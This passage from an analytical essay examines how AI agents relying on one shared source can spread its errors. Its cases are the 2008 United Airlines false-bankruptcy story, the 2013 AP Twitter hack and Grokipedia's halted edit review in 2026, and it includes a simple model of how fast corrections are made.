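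These audits covered search products, or models with web search, that answered one question at a time. Allaham and Diakopoulos, for example, treated each message in a longer conversation as a separate question. An agent that works on a task for hours may run dozens of searches, read documentation from a service such as Context7, and change code without citing anything, so its user sees the finished program and may never learn what the agent read.

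Researchers have not yet published a comparable audit of agents at work. Such an audit would need records of all the text in each agent's input, including pages it never cited. Companies that run agents could collect these records, since their software passes the text to the model. They could then measure how often two agents on similar tasks read the same passage.

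## Cases in which one shared source failed

Audits of AI search show which sources the systems normally cite, but not what happens when one of those sources fails. The best evidence on that comes from individual failures, some of which predate AI agents.

A shared source can contain mistakes, go out of date, include false text that someone planted on purpose, or become unavailable. An outage is usually obvious, but mistaken, outdated and planted text all look normal to an agent.

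Individual cases show that such failures can happen, but not how often. People write about dramatic failures and rarely about the days when the source worked. The Dutch news agency ANP released 119,452 items in 2014, so even a hundred serious errors would have been fewer than one in a thousand. But failures that go unnoticed also go unreported, so the known cases could make failure seem either more or less common than it is. To find the rate, researchers would have to check a random sample of a digest's entries against the primary sources.

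### An old bankruptcy story

On the morning of September 8, 2008, shares in the parent company of United Airlines lost about three quarters of their value within minutes because traders mistook its 2002 bankruptcy for a new one.

Carvalho, Klagge and Moench (2009), in *The Persistent Effects of a False News Shock*, traced how the story came back. A *Chicago Tribune* article from 2002 reportedly appeared among the most-viewed business stories on the website of the *Sun-Sentinel*, a Florida newspaper. The article had no date that tied it to 2002. A Google News program found and indexed the page. The next day, an employee of a financial information company found the article while searching for recent bankruptcies and sent a summary with a link to Bloomberg, whose terminals supply news to traders worldwide.

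The employee had some reason to think the story was new. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Tribune, Google trade blame in United Airlines stock fiasco*, the *Sun-Sentinel* page showed the date September 6, 2008, and an item about a current hurricane. But the article also gave United's share price as 97 cents, when the shares were trading at about $12. A trader could have noticed this by opening the link, but not by reading only Bloomberg's headline, "United Airlines files for Ch. 11 to cut costs".

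| Time (approximate) | Event | Share price |
|---|---|---|
| 10:53 | The summary reaches Bloomberg's service | $11.85 |
| 10:57 | The price begins to fall sharply | |
| 11:00 | The price reaches its lowest point | $3.00 |
| 11:03 | A headline appears on Bloomberg News terminals | |
| 11:07 | The Nasdaq exchange halts trading | about $8 |
| 11:16 | Bloomberg reports United's denial | |
| 11:29 | Bloomberg publishes its first correction | |
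| 12:30 | Trading resumes | about $11.25 |
| Close | | $10.92 |

The price reached its lowest point before the headline appeared, so the first sellers must have learned of the story some other way, perhaps from the summary. The price had recovered more than half of the loss before Bloomberg reported the denial, which suggests that some buyers already doubted the story.

The head of the newsletter that sent the summary, identified only as Lehmann in Catholic Online's report, became suspicious when his phones started ringing. He checked the other stories on Bloomberg and found that "we were the only ones reporting this". His newsletter didn't originate news, so he concluded that something was wrong and asked Bloomberg to withdraw the story. This check worked because other news organizations hadn't repeated the summary. If they had all republished it automatically, the story would have seemed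 confirmed.

The correction didn't restore the price at once. To estimate what the shares would have been worth without the false story, Carvalho and colleagues used a model fitted to the previous six months:

r − f = c + b₁(m − f) + b₂(a − f) + b₃(o − f) + e

Here r is the return on United's shares, f is the return on a safe investment, and m, a and o are the returns on the stock market, airline shares and crude oil. The b terms measure how strongly United's shares usually moved with each of these, c is a constant, and e is the part the model does not explain.

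After three trading sessions, the price was still more than two standard deviations below the model's estimate. It didn't reach that estimate until the seventh day, although everyone could have known since the first morning that the story was old. Carvalho and colleagues tested several explanations, including a loss of trust in information about the company, and found no support for any of them. The model explained only about 40% of the usual variation in United's shares. The bank Lehman Brothers also collapsed a week after the false story. Adding a measure of the health of American banks barely changed the result, but this is still a single event in an unusual month.

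The error also affected companies the article wasn't about. Shares in four other large American airlines fell 26% to 32% at their lowest that day and closed 2.5% to 5.3% down. Traders had probably inferred that a bankruptcy at United meant trouble for the whole industry. Agents could likewise draw conclusions from a false statement in a digest, and correcting the digest wouldn't automatically correct those conclusions.

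### A false message from a trusted account

In April 2013, someone took control of the Associated Press's Twitter account. At 1:07 p.m. on April 23, according to KQED's *How a Phony Tweet Moved the Markets*, the account posted a false report of two explosions at the White House and an injury to President Barack Obama.

The account had 1.9 million followers (O'Rourke, 2013, *Too Fast for the Market*), and users passed the message on 4,000 times in less than five minutes (Privacy International, *False tweet sparks market crash via automated trading*). The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell 0.93% in three minutes. Daily Maverick (2013), using data from Thomson Reuters, puts the loss at $136.5 billion. This was a loss on paper, covering every share in the index. Only people who sold during the dip lost money, and the people who bought from them gained.

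AP's communications staff announced within minutes that someone had hacked the account, and the market recovered. They had to use another channel because readers had no reason to trust the account. A digest maker that lost control of its own text would also need another channel to warn its readers.

Automated trading probably started the fall, though the evidence is thinner than some accounts suggest. Rogow (2013), in *Hoax Shows Growth in Algorithmic Trading*, reports that the selling began with a program that searches news sources it treats as legitimate for word combinations such as "explosion" and "White House". Programmers and traders thought a fairly small firm might have run it. Two weeks later, regulators had not identified any firm, and the academic article *Social Media, Financial Algorithms and the Hack Crash* warns that the speed of the crash and the secrecy of the programs make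 its causes hard to establish. People were trading too. More than 620,000 contracts in the main S&P 500 futures changed hands between 1:09 and 1:12 p.m., and a broker quoted in The Fiscal Times' *How One Phony Tweet Caused Market-Wide Chaos* (2013) remembered ringing phones and shouting from other desks.

Privacy International points out that the trading programs worked as their designers intended. A program that sells on bad news from AP will usually be right, because AP usually is. Testing each program separately on genuine news would not have revealed the weakness, which was that they all trusted the same account. The programs resembled the voters in Estlund's "blind partial deference", who follow a newspaper but cannot tell when it is wrong.

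Regulators treated the event as a problem with connected systems rather than with AP alone. A week later, Bart Chilton, a commissioner at the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission, argued in *Meltdown Moments* (2013) that electronic trading and social media each had benefits but could combine badly. Firstpost reports that the commission's chairman, Gary Gensler, wanted the agency to finish a long-delayed policy document.

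### An encyclopedia that stopped updating

Grokipedia, the encyclopedia written by xAI's language model, has contained errors and outdated material. Dataconomy reports that *The Guardian* found ChatGPT citing it for claims about the historian Sir Richard Evans that the newspaper had already debunked. ChatGPT did not cite Grokipedia on subjects where the encyclopedia's inaccuracies had been widely reported, such as HIV/AIDS, but did cite it on more obscure ones, where fewer users could recognize a mistake. Anthropic's Claude also cited Grokipedia on some questions, so an error there could reach users of both assistants, though this does not show that both repeated the same false claim.

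The staleness took longer to notice. DiResta and Robertson (2026), in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn't Tell Anyone*, noticed that some suggested corrections had been waiting for more than six weeks, although the median decision had taken about three minutes in the encyclopedia's first months. To test whether the model was avoiding sensitive subjects, they suggested an uncontroversial update saying that the rocket company SpaceX had begun selling shares to the public. They got no decision, and other users' suggestions about the same event were also still waiting.

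They then examined 34,519 pages, which had 225,496 suggested edits in total. None of the decisions on these edits dated from the previous three months, and 13,002 suggestions were still unresolved. To check whether Grokipedia was changing articles without recording it, they compared archived copies of about 480 pages from before and after April 24, 2026, and found no changes to the main text. If those pages had been a random sample, the share of articles that had changed would very likely be below 1%. They weren't a random sample, but the result fits the lack of recent decisions on suggested edits.

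There had been signs of trouble earlier. Two automated editors, which had made 57.8% of all edit requests, stopped in stages between March and mid-April. The public log of corrections had also become unreliable. After an apparent rewrite of the whole encyclopedia on March 14, the log began to show many accepted edits as rejected, because it could no longer find the passages they referred to. Nine of ten early edits to the article on the actress Prunella Scales now appeared as rejected, although the article seemed to include their content. Anyone who relied on the log would have thought Grokipedia had refused corrections it had made.

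It is much less clear how far the stale text spread. The analytics company Ahrefs published the estimate of 356,000 citations in AI systems in March 2026, before the halt, so it doesn't cover citations after the articles froze. That total is also only about 1.4% of the roughly 25 million citations that Wikipedia received. Stan Ventures, a search marketing firm, reports that ChatGPT's citations of Grokipedia fell from 26 a day to zero in about 75 days, while Google's AI Overviews still cited it occasionally in April. The firm is not a strong source, and so low a daily count must come from a limited sample of questions. But if the report is right, ChatGPT had largely stopped citing Grokipedia by the time the articles froze.

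Stan Ventures also found that AI citations of Grokipedia closely followed its position in Google's search results. Google's ranking may therefore have reduced several assistants' exposure to Grokipedia without any of their makers deciding to drop it. The assistants' shared dependence on Google's index could have limited the damage from relying on Grokipedia.

People who read Grokipedia directly were certainly exposed, since it had an estimated 6.7 million visits in June 2026, during the halt. The harm would depend on what they read, because an article about World War II goes out of date much more slowly than one about a company.

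By October 1, Grokipedia was accepting edits again, according to IT之家's *马斯克的AI维基百科Grokipedia推出v0.3版本* (2026), a Chinese news report. The halt had therefore lasted more than three months and at most a little over five. Bloomberg corrected the United story 26 minutes after its headline appeared. Part of the reason for the difference is probably that a false bankruptcy report costs traders money immediately, so they make phone calls to check it, while a reader of an outdated article may never notice the problem.

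### When a source disappears

An outage leaves agents without information rather than with false information. In November 2026, a small cooperative had a partial outage of this kind when its chat assistant got only dead links from Brave. Any other service that collected Brave's results in the same way would probably have failed too.

Users can see a dead link, but an agent may hide an outage by answering from its model's memory or from whatever source is still available. Although Reddit stayed online, the fall in ChatGPT's Reddit citations in August 2026 shows how hard such a substitution is to see, because ChatGPT kept answering and cited other sources.

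Stopping a shared service can also be the right response to a fault. Nasdaq halted trading in United shares for 83 minutes, long enough for the denial and the correction to reach traders before they could sell again. A digest maker could withdraw a doubtful article until someone had checked it, though agents would also lose the accurate parts. At Grokipedia, by contrast, the editing stopped but the articles stayed available, and agents had no warning that they should look elsewhere.

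### One correction for everyone

The main argument for a shared source is that its owner can correct a mistake once for everybody. With many separate sources, someone has to find each mistake and persuade each owner to fix it.

Suppose agents look up a drug's maximum dose 1,000 times a day. If they all use a single digest, and it gives the wrong dose for a day before an editor fixes it, they get 1,000 wrong answers. If they instead spread their lookups evenly over 100 websites, five of which have the wrong dose, they get only 50 wrong answers a day. But if those five sites take 60 days to correct, the total is 3,000. The digest does less harm, even though its error reached every agent.

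The comparison depends on how quickly the digest's editors act. If they take more than three days, the separate websites do better. If they take 100 days, the digest produces 100,000 wrong lookups. Grokipedia had been frozen for roughly 100 days when DiResta and Robertson published their analysis.

Separate sources also make some errors easier to notice. With 100 websites, an agent that compares a few will sometimes find two different doses and have a reason to investigate. Agents that share a digest all give the same wrong dose, so comparing their answers doesn't reveal the error. Someone has to check the digest against a primary source or an independent report, as Lehmann did when he looked for other stories about United.

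Central editing gives influence to whoever takes part in it. Thirteen people made 42.6% of the edits humans suggested in DiResta and Robertson's sample, nearly 40,000 in total. Before the halt, Grokipedia's model approved or carried out 76.5% of the suggested factual updates. Many of these were probably useful corrections, but the logs also contained spam, vandalism and attempts to slant articles politically. A system that accepts corrections within minutes can quickly accept a false one and pass it to every reader.

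A correction also helps only the agents that read the source again. When Dutch news websites copied ANP reports, each copy was another page that would need correcting if the report was wrong. An agent that saves a passage in its notes also creates a copy to correct, though on a smaller scale. The cache behind OpenAI's Codex helps keep out text planted on live pages, but it also keeps out corrections until OpenAI updates its copy.
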